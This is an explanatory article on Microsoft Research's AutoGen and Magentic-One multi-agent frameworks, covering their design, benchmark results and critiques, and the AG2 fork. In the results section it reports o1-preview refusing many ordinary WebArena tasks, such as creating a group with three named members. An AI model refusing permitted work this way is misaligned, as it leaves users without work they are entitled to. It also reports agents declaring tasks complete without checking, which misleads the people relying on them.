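# AutoGen and Magentic-One: Microsoft Research's multi-agent frameworks

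## What is AutoGen and how do its agents work together?

AutoGen is an open-source framework for building applications in which several AI agents exchange messages to complete a task. Researchers at Microsoft Research, Pennsylvania State University, the University of Washington and Xidian University first described it in August 2023. In November 2024, Microsoft Research released Magentic-One, a ready-made team of five agents that runs on AutoGen and works with web pages, files and code.

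A large language model is trained on text to continue whatever text it receives. By itself it cannot open a web page or run the code it writes. An agent is a program, usually driven by a language model, that receives messages, chooses actions and reports results. A tool is something an agent uses to do more than produce text, such as a browser, a file reader or a code runner. Some of AutoGen's agents contain no language model, which matters when judging the experiments.

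### From FLAML to AutoGen

AutoGen began inside FLAML, an open-source library that automates the choice and tuning of machine-learning models. Qingyun Wu, later an assistant professor at Penn State, worked on FLAML with Chi Wang of Microsoft Research during an internship there. In an interview with Forward Future, a website about AI, Wu said the agent work started with mathematics, partly because mathematical answers are easy to check. At first, one agent wrote code and another validated or debugged it. The team moved AutoGen from FLAML to its own repository in October 2023, according to *What's new in AutoGen?* (Wang, 2024).

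A forerunner, *MathChat* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023), had appeared that June. It paired GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, with a small program that acted as the user. The program extracted the code from GPT-4's messages, ran it and sent back the results, and the exchange could last up to 15 messages. *AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) described a general framework that lets developers build this kind of exchange for many kinds of tasks.

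### Conversable agents and automatic replies

AutoGen's basic unit is the conversable agent, which can send, receive and answer messages and keeps a record of them. The developer decides whether its answers come from a language model, a tool, a person or some combination of these.

AutoGen supplies two standard types of agent. The AssistantAgent runs on a language model and has a long system message, or standing instruction, to solve problems by writing code. The UserProxyAgent stands in for the user. It can ask a person for input, and run the code in a message and return the output. By default, it needs no language model.

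The two can talk without anyone directing them, because each message triggers the next:

1. An agent receives a message.
2. AutoGen calls that agent's reply function, which queries the model, runs code or asks a person.
3. The agent sends the result back to the sender, and the same steps begin at the other end.
4. The exchange stops when it meets a termination condition, for example a message with the word "TERMINATE" or a limit on the number of automatic replies.

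Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a chart of changes in Meta's and Tesla's share prices since the start of the year. The user proxy passes the request to the assistant, whose model writes a Python script. The user proxy runs the script and gets an error because the computer lacks yfinance, a package that fetches market prices. It sends the error text to the assistant as the next message, and the assistant replies with instructions to install the package and run the script again. The user proxy does both, producing a chart with prices in dollars.

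The person who asked wanted something else and types, "No, please plot % change!" Like the error, this reaches the assistant as a message to answer. The assistant sends revised code, and the user proxy produces a chart of the percentage change. The developer does not have to write separate procedures for software errors and dissatisfied users.

### Conversation programming

Wu and colleagues call this way of building software "conversation programming". The developer defines the agents, then specifies how each one produces its replies (the computation) and when, or under what conditions, it replies (the control flow). The developer can do this in ordinary language, Python, or both.

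Much of the control over AutoGen's agents is written in plain English. The assistant's default system message tells the model to correct its code when the last result shows an error, and to reply "TERMINATE" when the task is complete. In a question-answering application, the developers instructed the assistant to reply "UPDATE CONTEXT" whenever the passages it was given did not contain the answer. The user proxy then fetched the next most similar passages and asked the question again. About 19.4% of the test questions triggered at least one such retrieval.

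Language models do not follow every instruction, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, so developers can use Python to set the stopping rule, the maximum number of replies and how code runs. Control can also pass between Python and a model, as when a Python reply function queries the model for a decision or the model proposes a call to a Python function. AutoGen can also reduce the amount of code developers have to write. With AutoGen, the core of OptiGuide, an existing supply-chain application, shrank from more than 430 lines to 100.

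### Fixed and dynamic conversations

In a fixed pattern, the same agents speak in the same order whatever the input. The two stock-chart agents, for example, take turns. In a dynamic pattern, the conversation so far determines who speaks next.

A developer can create a dynamic pattern by writing a reply function that keeps one conversation open while the agent conducts another. In the paper's chess application, for example, a player agent submits each move to a board agent, which checks it against the rules and returns an error if the move is illegal. The opponent sees the move only after the board agent has accepted it.

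A model can also bring in another agent by calling a function. In a tutoring example, a student works with an assistant that can call "ask_for_expert" when its own solution isn't good enough. The call opens a separate conversation between a human expert and the expert's assistant, and the last message of that conversation goes back to the student's assistant.

Group chat is the loosest arrangement. A manager agent repeatedly selects the next speaker, collects that agent's message, and broadcasts it to all the others, so every participant works from the same record. The manager selects speakers by prompting a language model, so the wording of the prompt can change the course of the conversation.

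Wu and colleagues tested two wordings of the manager's prompt for choosing the next speaker in a pilot on 12 tasks that they wrote by hand. One wording framed the choice as role play, while the other just listed the roles, the chat history and the next speaker's task. The group consisted of a user proxy, an engineer, a critic and a code executor. One task was to calculate the profit from buying 200 Apple shares at the month's lowest price and selling them at its highest, and to save the result in a file. An ordinary pair of agents, an assistant and a user proxy, attempted the same tasks.

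| | Two agents | Group chat, role-play prompt | Group chat, task-based prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, tasks solved out of 12 | 9 | 11 | 8 |
| GPT-4, average model calls | 6.8 | 4.5 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, tasks solved out of 12 | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, average model calls | 9.9 | 5.3 | 4 |

The paper reports that the role-play prompt led to more successes and fewer model calls than the task-based one. Its figures support the first claim but contradict the second, since the task-based prompt used the fewest calls with both models. Role play saved calls only compared with the two-agent pair, which often failed to stop when it should have (on 9 tasks with GPT-3.5-turbo and 3 with GPT-4). With 12 tasks, a difference of two or three could easily be due to chance.

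### A third agent for household tasks

A larger test used ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household chores such as putting a hot apple in the fridge. A task can take more than 40 steps. Wu and colleagues had an assistant agent propose each action and an executor agent carry it out and report what happened. Running on GPT-3.5-turbo, the pair completed an average of 54% of the 134 tasks. ReAct, an earlier method in which one model alternates between reasoning and acting, also scored 54%, though on an older model.

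The pair often got stuck in loops, commonly because the model confused finding an object with picking it up. The researchers added a "grounding" agent, which supplied basic facts such as "You must find and take the object before you can examine it." It did so at the start of each task and whenever the assistant gave the same action three times in a row. Average success rose by 15 percentage points to 69%.

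It is hard to say how much of that gain needed a third agent. The researchers chose the facts after working out what the assistant had got wrong in failed attempts. The comparison included no single-agent system with the same facts in its prompt. A few lines of ordinary code could also have detected the repetition and inserted the reminder.

A more recent experiment on ALFWorld controlled for the amount of computing. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared one agent with a team after an automated search had improved each. The single agent gained 9.7 percentage points over the starting version and the team gained 11.2, a difference well within the noise. The two also tied when the team had two to three times as much computing.

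### What the mathematics result proves

The best-known result in the 2023 paper comes from MATH, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of competition math problems. On the full test set of 5,000 problems, AutoGen's two standard agents solved 69.48%, while GPT-4 alone solved 55.18%. On a smaller set of 120 problems from the hardest level, the pair also beat ChatGPT with Code Interpreter, an OpenAI product that let the model write and run Python. The researchers did not test that product on the full set because it needed too much manual work and OpenAI limited messages per hour.

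The 14-point gain cannot be credited to having several agents, because only the assistant in the winning pair used a language model. The other agent ran the code, and many developers would call this arrangement one agent with a tool.

The GPT-4 baseline almost certainly could not run code. The paper calls it "vanilla GPT-4" and lists it separately from ChatGPT with Code Interpreter. In MathChat, a paper by some of the same researchers, "vanilla" refers to a prompt for GPT-4 to solve the problem carefully, without Python. The comparison is therefore between GPT-4 with a code runner and several attempts at using it, and GPT-4 with neither.

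A fairer baseline was available at the time. In *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 Code Interpreter on MATH as a single model. It scored 69.69%, practically the same as AutoGen's two agents. The comparison is imperfect because the two teams used different prompts and got quite different scores for GPT-4 without code (Zhou and colleagues list 42.20%, or 50.36% with step-by-step reasoning). Still, a second agent was not necessary to reach AutoGen's score.

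Zhou and colleagues also looked at where the improvement came from. Letting the model run one block of code raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points over a prompt that forbade code. Unrestricted code use raised it further because the model could read the output and correct its mistakes. Asking the model to check its answer in words did not improve the score (69.29%), but asking it to check with code raised the score to 73.54%. With 16 attempts per problem and a vote weighted by the code checks, it reached 84.32%.

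MathChat gives a rough idea of how much conversation contributes. Wu, Jia and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 1,192 problems from the hardest level of MATH. It solved 28.69% without tools, 37.67% or 39.60% when it wrote a single program for each problem, depending on the prompt, and 44.71% with MathChat's back-and-forth. So 9 to 11 points came with code, and another 5 to 7 with the chance to see results and continue. The second gain is not purely the effect of conversation, because the MathChat prompt also offered the model a choice of strategies.

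The AutoGen paper contains similar evidence. On the 120 hard problems, a debate between three agents without tools scored below GPT-4 alone. So did a single agent from LangChain, another framework, even though it could run Python. Being able to run code was evidently not enough if the surrounding program used it badly. Wu and colleagues also tried CAMEL, a system of role-playing agents, and attributed its poor results mainly to the fact that it could not run code or use other tools.

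Another difficulty with the baseline is that a pair of agents may query its model many times for each problem, which can distort the comparison. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audited nine studies of multi-agent systems and found 123 paired comparisons in which the agents beat a single pass by one model. In 53 of them, the lead disappeared when the single model could sample several answers.

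Prompts can matter as much as the arrangement of the agents. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied several frameworks, including AG2, which some of AutoGen's founders started from a copy of AutoGen's code. According to *More Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, a summary of the research, AG2 initially solved 84.3% of a set of mathematics problems. Better prompts raised this to 89%, and a new arrangement of agents raised it to 88.8%.

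The most direct test is to have one agent play every role. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) took teams produced by two automatic design methods and ran each as a single conversation in which GPT-4o mini received the instructions for each role in turn. On MATH, one team scored 55.6% with separate agents and 53.8% as a single agent, while the other scored 53.4% and 54.1%. By the researchers' estimate, the single agent was cheaper in both cases, because the model did not have to process the shared text again for each role. But on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several documents, the first team's score dropped from 72.1 to 68.4 when one agent took over all the roles.

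## How does Magentic-One carry out a task, and how well did it do?

One of Magentic-One's five agents, the Orchestrator, makes the plan, gives the other four their instructions and judges whether they are getting anywhere. Fourney, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Magentic-One*, divided the work by tool, because agents with human job titles, such as researcher and data analyst, might all need a browser. The four workers are:

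- **WebSurfer**, which operates a web browser. It turns each request into a single action, such as a click or a search, then returns a screenshot and a written description of the page. It can also answer a question about a whole document, so the Orchestrator need not keep telling it to scroll.
- **FileSurfer**, which reads local files through a viewer that cannot change them. The viewer handles PDFs, Office documents, images and audio.
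- **Coder**, which writes programs and analyzes what the other agents have found.
- **ComputerTerminal**, which runs the Coder's programs and can install software libraries. It contains no language model.

With this arrangement, the Orchestrator chooses among four agents at each step, while a single agent might have to choose among dozens of actions. Fourney and colleagues suggest that the smaller choice may be easier for models.

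### Two loops and two ledgers

The Orchestrator works in an outer loop, which sets the plan, and an inner loop, which carries it out.

The outer loop starts when a task arrives. The Orchestrator writes a task ledger that lists the facts it has been given, facts to look up, facts to work out and educated guesses. The guesses let it use information from the model's training without treating it as established. The Orchestrator then reads the descriptions of its team and adds a step-by-step plan in ordinary language. The plan guides the agents, but none of them has to follow it exactly.

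At each step of the inner loop, the Orchestrator fills in a progress ledger by answering five questions:

1. Is the request fully satisfied?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which agent should act next?
5. What instruction should that agent get?

The Orchestrator also keeps a stall counter, which it raises by one whenever it detects a loop or a lack of progress. In the experiments, the team could continue while the counter was at 2 or less. Above that, the Orchestrator returns to the outer loop, considers what went wrong, and revises the ledger and the plan. Every agent then clears its memory and starts again. The process ends when the Orchestrator judges the task complete or the team reaches a limit on time or attempts. If the team reaches a limit, it may have to report its best guess.

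### One question from start to finish

*Magentic-One*, the announcement of the system by Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, shows the system's agents working on a question from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. The question comes with an image of a Python script and a list of strings. Running the script on the strings produces the web address of a C++ program. The answer is the sum of two integers that this program helps to find.

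The order of the agents below follows the announcement. The ledger entries, the stall and the recovery are illustrative.

1. The Orchestrator lists the image and the strings as given facts, the C++ code as something to look up, and the address and the sum as things to work out (illustrative). It writes a plan.
2. The FileSurfer extracts the Python script from the image.
3. The Coder analyzes the script and the ComputerTerminal runs it, which produces an address.
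4. The WebSurfer tries the address. Suppose that the FileSurfer misread one character of the script, so the page does not exist (illustrative). Three failed attempts take the stall counter to 3.
5. The Orchestrator goes back to the outer loop, records that the script may contain a reading error and plans to check the image again (illustrative). The agents clear their memories, so this note in the ledger is what keeps them from making the same mistake.
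6. With the correct address, the WebSurfer opens the page and extracts the C++ code. The Coder analyzes it and the ComputerTerminal runs it.
7. The Orchestrator decides that the request is satisfied and reports the sum.

### AutoGenBench and the three benchmarks

Fourney and colleagues built a testing tool, AutoGenBench, to keep one test from affecting the next. Agents can change the computer they run on by installing libraries or deleting files. A second system might then do better only because the first had already installed a library it needed. AutoGenBench starts every task in a new container, a software environment isolated from the host computer, and stores the logs outside the container. It can also repeat tasks to measure how much the results vary.

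They used it to run Magentic-One, on version 0.4 of AutoGen, on three benchmarks between August and October 2024:

- GAIA has 465 questions with short answers that a program can check. One asks which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The researchers report results for the 300 test questions, whose answers are not public.
- AssistantBench has 214 time-consuming questions about real websites, such as which supermarkets near Lincoln Park in Chicago sell ready-to-eat salad for under $15. Its accuracy score gives partial credit. The test set has 181 questions.
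- WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop and a forum. A script checks the answer and the state of the site afterward, for example whether a comment has appeared.

The team was the same for all three, apart from instructions on the format of answers and some help with WebArena's logins and websites.

### The results in 2024

In the basic version, every agent with a language model used OpenAI's GPT-4o. A second version used o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained for reasoning, for the Coder and the Orchestrator's outer loop. The table gives percentages with 95% error bars.

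| | GAIA | AssistantBench (accuracy) | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, GPT-4o | 32.33 ± 5.3 | 25.3 ± 6.3 | 32.8 ± 3.2 |
| Magentic-One, GPT-4o and o1-preview | 38.00 ± 5.5 | 27.7 ± 6.5 | not reported |
| GPT-4 alone | 6.67 ± 2.8 | 16.5 ± 5.4 | 14.9 ± 2.4 |
| Best other system, October 2024 | 40.53 ± 5.6 | 26.4 ± 6.4 | 57.1 ± 3.4 |
| People | 92.00 ± 3.1 | not reported | 78.2 ± 2.8 |

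The second version has no WebArena score because o1-preview refused 26% of the tasks on the GitLab site and 12% of those in shop administration. One refused task was to create a group with three named members.

On AssistantBench, partial credit makes a large difference. Magentic-One's best version got only 13.3% of the answers exactly right.

Fourney and colleagues call Magentic-One "statistically comparable" to the best systems on GAIA and AssistantBench. By this they mean that a z-test, which compares the gap between two scores with the gap that chance could produce, found no significant difference at the 5% level. For the top two GAIA scores, with 300 questions each and a pooled success rate of 39.27%, the calculation is:

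z = (0.4053 − 0.3800) / √(0.3927 × 0.6073 × (1/300 + 1/300)) ≈ 0.6

A difference is significant only if z is at least 1.96, so the test finds no significant difference between the two systems. It would also have found none between Magentic-One and a system that scored 45% or 31%, so "comparable" is a weak claim. Even the gain from adding o1-preview (z ≈ 1.5) is not significant. A test that paired the two systems' results question by question would be more sensitive, but the leaderboards published only overall scores.

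The researchers report that Jace.AI (57.1%) and WebPilot (37.2%) did significantly better than Magentic-One on WebArena. Jace.AI's lead is clearly significant, but WebPilot's has a z-score of about 1.9, just below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

WebArena has no hidden test set, so Fourney and colleagues split its tasks in two and used one part to debug their setup. Magentic-One completed 148 of the 422 tasks in that part (35.1%) and 119 of the other 390 (30.5%). They took this gap as a sign of at least mild over-fitting, meaning that the system had become tuned to the tasks they had worked with. But the same test gives a z of about 1.4, so the gap is not significant at the 5% level they used. Over-fitting may well have occurred, since debugging on a set of tasks tends to favor those tasks, but these numbers do not establish it.

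The Magentic-One paper also suggests that the system competes better on hard tasks than on easy ones, perhaps because planning helps only over many steps. The AssistantBench results fit this idea, but the GAIA results do not. On GAIA, the version with o1-preview was slightly ahead of the top system on the easiest level (54.84% to 53.76%) and behind it on the two harder ones.

### Which parts mattered

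An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much performance falls. Fourney and colleagues ran several on GAIA's 165 validation questions with the GPT-4o version of Magentic-One.

In one experiment, the researchers replaced the Orchestrator with AutoGen's ordinary group chat, which only chose the next speaker, and performance fell by 31%. Removing a single worker lowered performance by between 21% (the Coder or the ComputerTerminal) and 39% (the FileSurfer). These must be relative losses, since a system that solves about a third of the questions cannot lose 39 percentage points. If Magentic-One did about as well on these questions as on the test set, a 21% loss is about 11 questions, few enough that chance may have played a part.

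The remaining agents sometimes compensated for the missing ones. Without the Coder and the ComputerTerminal, the FileSurfer read a program and predicted its output, and the team looked for an online PDF viewer when it lacked the FileSurfer.

The experiments give good reason to think that the tools and the ledgers matter, but they don't show that the work has to be split among several agents. Removing the WebSurfer also removes the browser, which would hurt a single agent too. The group-chat version lost the plan, the progress checks, the loop detection and the explicit instructions together, but a single agent could also keep a plan and check its own progress.

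### How it failed

To find common errors, the researchers had GPT-4o write a post-mortem of each task log, label the causes and merge similar labels. The most common label was for persisting with something that did not work, such as repeating a failed web search without changing the words. Next came declaring a task complete without checking the result, followed by getting lost in a website's menus, which was especially common on WebArena. Magentic-One has a loop detector, but it relies on the Orchestrator's model to detect the repetition, and some logs show the Orchestrator itself repeatedly assigning the same flawed approach.

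A language model's diagnoses of failures should be treated with some caution. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues, including AutoGen's creators Chi Wang and Qingyun Wu, had people mark the agent and step that caused each failure in a collection of logs. Some of the logs came from Magentic-One's attempts at GAIA and AssistantBench, where the WebSurfer made most of the decisive mistakes. The best automated methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Finding themes across many logs is easier than locating one mistake, but GPT-4o also had to name a root cause in its post-mortems.

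Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types. The systems they studied had agents working in a shared process, as Magentic-One's do. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), some of the 14, including repeated steps and lost conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. Teams whose agents serve different people and hold private information fail in other ways, some of which have no counterpart among the 14.

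Other failures follow from the design. The Coder writes a complete new program every time, even to fix a small bug, and sometimes relies on functions from an earlier program that are no longer available. The WebSurfer cannot drag or hover, which makes online maps difficult to use. The agents carry nothing they learn from one task to the next, so on WebArena they repeatedly had to work out how to find a user's profile. Agents not needed for a task can also distract the Orchestrator.

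### Cost and later scores

Most tasks took dozens of model calls. Fourney and colleagues estimated that each task perhaps cost several US dollars and took tens of minutes, though they did not formally measure either.

Similar scores soon became much cheaper. *GAIA Benchmark*, a Princeton leaderboard that records costs, lists an agent that used DeepSeek V3 to solve 36.36% of the 165 validation questions for $4.97, or 3 cents per question. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a high reasoning setting, the same agent solved 64.24% for about 74 cents per question. The answers to these questions are public, so the scores are not strictly comparable with Magentic-One's on the hidden test.

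In July 2026, the best hidden-test score on GAIA's official leaderboard was 93.36%, slightly above the human score of 92%. The entry, dated June 3, 2026, lists four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. WebArena has proved harder. Steel, a company that tracks agent benchmarks, listed a best result of 74.3% in July 2026, still below the human score.

### Would one agent have done as well?

Fourney and colleagues believe that the multi-agent design is a main reason for Magentic-One's performance, and they note that most other top systems in 2024 had such a design. That is weak evidence, because a popular design will fill the top of a leaderboard even if it gives no advantage. Testing the belief would require comparing Magentic-One with a single GPT-4o agent that has the same browser, file viewer, code runner, ledgers and budget. The researchers did not make this comparison, and they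 leave measuring any advantage over single agents to future work.

Some of that work now exists for other systems. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. One kind, the centralized team, has an orchestrator directing the other agents, as in Magentic-One. Its results depended heavily on the task:

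| Task | Single agent | Centralized team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | about the same | +0.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

In the financial tasks, several agents could research different sources at the same time. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. The team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, even though every agent could already see the inventory. It used much of its budget on messages.

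Magentic-One's Orchestrator calls one agent at a time, so it cannot gain from parallel research in this way. The web tasks are also the most similar of the three to Magentic-One's own benchmarks, and the centralized team had almost no advantage on them.

Other findings from the same study are more favorable to Magentic-One. Extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent solved more than about 45% of the tasks, and GPT-4o on GAIA was probably well below that. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) similarly found that splitting the work between a planner and an executor, with the same model and tools, helped weaker models modestly, but the single agent remained competitive and cost less. A separate planner may have been more useful in 2024 than it would be with a stronger model.

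Another possible benefit is that each agent has less to read. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue from information theory that messages between agents can lose information but cannot add any. With equal numbers of reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model produces while thinking), single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require several facts. But the argument assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of everything it is given. When it loses track of a long record, a team can match it. The WebSurfer can read a whole document and return only the answer, which could help by keeping the record shorter, although a single agent could call the same function as a tool.

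The team's design also matters. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six methods that build teams automatically. Asking one model five times and taking the most common answer generally worked better than these teams, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The exception was a set of very hard mathematics questions, on which teams running on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better.

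The researchers then designed a team by hand to work out from price tables which of several investors reached a profit target first or last, a task with separable parts. Ordinary Python code coordinated the agents. This team balanced accuracy and cost better than the single model did, except when it ran on GPT-4o, the main model in Magentic-One.

None of these studies compared Magentic-One with a single agent, and its tasks differ from theirs. But their results make it hard to assume without evidence that a team is better. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) likewise places the burden of proof on the multi-agent design for agents that deal directly with users.

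## Who took up AutoGen, and why did Microsoft replace it?

AutoGen attracted developers quickly. In October 2023, the month it got its own repository, it was the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Wu and colleagues. GitHub users can "star" a project, which bookmarks it and adds to a public count. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded 25,963 stars for AutoGen in May 2024 and 49,246 by the end of August 2025. Star History's *microsoft/autogen* (2026) showed about 57,800 on May 10, 2026.

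GitHub stars measure interest better than they measure use, because people can star a project without installing it. AutoGen had about 50,400 stars in October 2025, when Microsoft stopped adding significant features. In July 2026, Atlan, a software vendor, counted just over 60,000, roughly five times as many as AutoGen's successor had.

Downloads are a closer measure of use, but they can also mislead, since automated systems may download the same package every time they test a program. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms listed 256,954 downloads in a month for *autogen-agentchat*, Microsoft's main AutoGen package, and about 690,000 for pyautogen, which AG2 was publishing at the time. AG2's repository had only 2,289 stars to Microsoft's 43,196. Much of pyautogen's lead in downloads probably came from its name, because AutoGen's original instructions told people to install pyautogen, and existing programs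 and tutorials still used that name after AG2 took over the package.

By October 2025, 559 people had contributed to the project, according to Microsoft's *AutoGen Update*. Detailed accounts of companies using it are harder to find. In March 2024, Wang cited the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, whose data science department was using AutoGen to develop its own multi-agent framework. Wang also mentioned hundreds of example applications. Microsoft reported using AutoGen in many of its research and production systems. These accounts come from people promoting the framework, and they don't show how many organizations came to depend on it.

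### What version 0.4 changed

The first design coped poorly with this growth. Microsoft's *AutoGen v0.4* acknowledged that users had struggled with the architecture, an inefficient programming interface, and limited ways to find errors or intervene. Saplin, an outside contributor, found in *Microsoft Autogen Has Split in 2... Wait 3... No, 4 Parts* that the code had become disorganized. Marc Sweet, an architect of the new version at Microsoft, commented there that the old one was limited to chat, unable to scale, and synchronous, meaning that it waited for each step to finish before going on.

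Microsoft rewrote the framework from scratch, previewing version 0.4 in October 2024 and releasing it in January 2025. Agents in the new version are asynchronous, so one can send a message and do other work while it waits for a reply. They are also event-driven, meaning they act in response to events such as the arrival of a message. Several agents can therefore work at once, on different computers if necessary.

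The stock-chart example from 2023 shows the difference. In the old version, the developer's program started the conversation by calling initiate_chat and then waited. A person could normally step in only when the user proxy asked for input. In version 0.4, the program can call run_stream, which passes on each message as it appears. In AutoGen Studio, a visual tool for building and running teams of agents, a user who noticed the script plotting dollars could pause the agents, ask for percentages and let them continue.

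Version 0.4 also added tracing, which records the messages and actions in a run. A developer whose agents were stuck in a loop could use the trace to find where the loop began. The trace can follow OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software, so companies can view it with tools they may already have.

Microsoft divided the new framework into three layers:

- **Core** runs the agents and delivers their messages, including between agents written in Python and agents written for .NET, Microsoft's software platform.
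- **AgentChat**, which runs on Core, supplies ready-made agents and teams. It is the layer most like the old AutoGen, with an assistant, a user proxy and replacements for group chat.
- **Extensions** connects agents to particular products and services, such as OpenAI's models or a code runner on Microsoft's cloud.

Magentic-One uses AgentChat and Extensions. Microsoft also rebuilt AutoGen Studio on AgentChat, but it recommends Studio only for prototypes.

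After the rewrite, programs written for version 0.2 would not run on 0.4 without changes. Microsoft published a migration guide and continued to maintain 0.2, but added no new features to it. Developers who were happy with the old design now had a reason to look for someone else to keep improving it.

### The split with AG2

AG2 began in September 2024 as a fork, a separate project that some of AutoGen's creators based on its code. On November 11, AG2 announced that its founders were "evolving AutoGen into AG2" under a new organization with open governance. Its administrators are Chi Wang, by then at Google DeepMind, and Qingyun Wu. AG2 kept AutoGen's older design, the package names autogen and pyautogen, and the community's Discord server.

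Wu told Forward Future that large corporations have their own priorities, which can slow a project or steer it away from what its community needs. Wu argued that a neutral home would let AutoGen's developers move faster and include more people. Saplin's account gives this some support, since it credits contributors from outside Microsoft with a large share of the changes, perhaps most, in late 2023 and early 2024.

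In *Clearing Up AutoGen Fork Confusion*, published on November 14, Microsoft's team wrote that its repository was still the official one and that most of the people who had worked on AutoGen from the beginning remained. The team had lost administrator access to the pyautogen package, and many of its members could no longer read or post on the Discord server. Microsoft added in an FAQ that the package had changed owners "without our involvement". Sweet accused AG2's founder of implying that the fork was the official project when it would have been easy to present it as a separate one.

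The two sides also disagreed about who could claim to have created AutoGen. On its GitHub page, AG2 describes its organizers as "AutoGen's original creators and maintainers". Gagan Bansal, the second author of the AutoGen paper and a Microsoft employee, objected when Saplin used similar words. He commented that AG2 came from "a subset of the initial 'creators'" and that only one full-time Microsoft employee had left the team.

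AG2's description is true of Wang and Wu. Wu was the first of the paper's 14 authors and Wang the last, and in May 2024 Microsoft's own repository listed both as AutoGen's creators and administrators. But Bansal and others had stayed, and readers can easily take the description to mean that all the creators left.

The split caused trouble for people installing the software. In mid-2025, Microsoft regained control of the pyautogen package and turned it into a pointer to its redesigned framework, as Microsoft's *Setup publishing for pyautogen package* records. A developer who installed pyautogen without specifying a version would have got the original AutoGen in mid-2024, AG2's code in early 2025 and Microsoft's redesign by the end of that year. Microsoft advised anyone who still wanted the original to specify version 0.2.

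AG2 eventually moved away from the old design as well. A page promoting its framework had offered "full backward compatibility" and warned that Microsoft's rewrite could break existing programs. But AG2 later explained that its developers had found it hard to adopt new ideas within the inherited architecture. In April 2026, AG2 (2026) announced that a new framework would take over at version 1.0.

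AG2's new version replaces group chat with a network, in which a central hub keeps a log and agents talk over channels with set rules. One kind of channel allows a single question and a single reply, and another has the agents speak in turn. Microsoft and AG2 had opposite interests in the old design, yet both replaced it, which is better evidence of its limits than Microsoft's account alone.

### The merger into Microsoft Agent Framework

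While it was rewriting AutoGen, Microsoft was developing Semantic Kernel, another open-source framework for building applications on language models. Semantic Kernel had stable connections to the systems that companies use, and Microsoft offered commercial support for it. By November 2024, Microsoft was planning to use AutoGen's new message-passing software inside Semantic Kernel.

On October 1, 2025, about nine months after releasing AutoGen 0.4, Microsoft announced that AutoGen and Semantic Kernel would merge into Microsoft Agent Framework. In *Introducing Microsoft Agent Framework*, Microsoft (2025) explained that developers wanted AutoGen's ways of coordinating agents together with Semantic Kernel's stability. The company rated AutoGen's readiness for large companies as "minimal".

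That rating is hard to reconcile with version 0.4, which already had tracing and could save a task and resume it later. A year earlier, Sweet had said that Semantic Kernel differed from AutoGen in the support it came with, not in stability or scale. Duplication was probably at least as important a reason for replacing AutoGen, since Microsoft was improving two frameworks with overlapping purposes and its customers had to choose between them.

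A good deal of AutoGen survives in the new framework. According to Microsoft, the way developers define and run a single agent is almost identical. For teams, *Microsoft Agent Framework Version 1.0* by Microsoft (2026) lists five arrangements that came from AutoGen and Microsoft Research:

- **Sequential**: agents work one after another.
- **Concurrent**: agents work at the same time.
- **Handoff**: one agent passes responsibility to another as the situation changes.
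- **Group chat**: agents share one conversation, as in AutoGen.
- **Magentic**: a manager agent works as Magentic-One's Orchestrator does, but with a team that the developer chooses.

The largest change is in how developers control a team. AutoGen's first design treated an application as a conversation. In Agent Framework, a developer can lay out a workflow as a graph, where each point is an agent or an ordinary function and the connections determine what happens next. In one of Microsoft's examples, a copywriter agent drafts an advertising line and then a reviewer agent comments on it, always in that order. AutoGen could also run agents in a fixed order, but Agent Framework builds all five team arrangements on these workflows, including those in which a model chooses the next step. A workflow can also save its state at checkpoints and continue after an interruption.

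The framework reached version 1.0 on April 3, 2026, with a commitment to long-term support. Microsoft's 2025 announcement named several companies already testing it. KPMG was building a system for audit work, BMW was analyzing data from test vehicles, and Commerzbank was piloting customer support with an avatar. These accounts, like those of AutoGen's use, come from Microsoft and its customers.

Development was still active in December 2026. In *Engineering Durable AI Agents for Production*, Dresher (2026) described a newly released extension that lets agents recover after a crash. Suppose a support agent opens a ticket, but the application times out before it gets the reply. The chat history contains the customer's request but doesn't show whether the agent finished the job, so retrying might open a second ticket. The extension therefore stores proof of completed requests separately from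 the conversation. If the crash comes after the agent opens the ticket but before the extension records the request as complete, a retry could still open a duplicate, so the ticketing tool needs its own check.

### What maintenance mode means for AutoGen's users

In the October 2025 announcement, the maintainer Eric Zhu promised that AutoGen would "continue to receive critical bug fixes and security patches". Microsoft told VentureBeat much the same and added that it planned no changes that would break existing programs. AutoGen is now in maintenance mode, which means it gets fixes but no new features.

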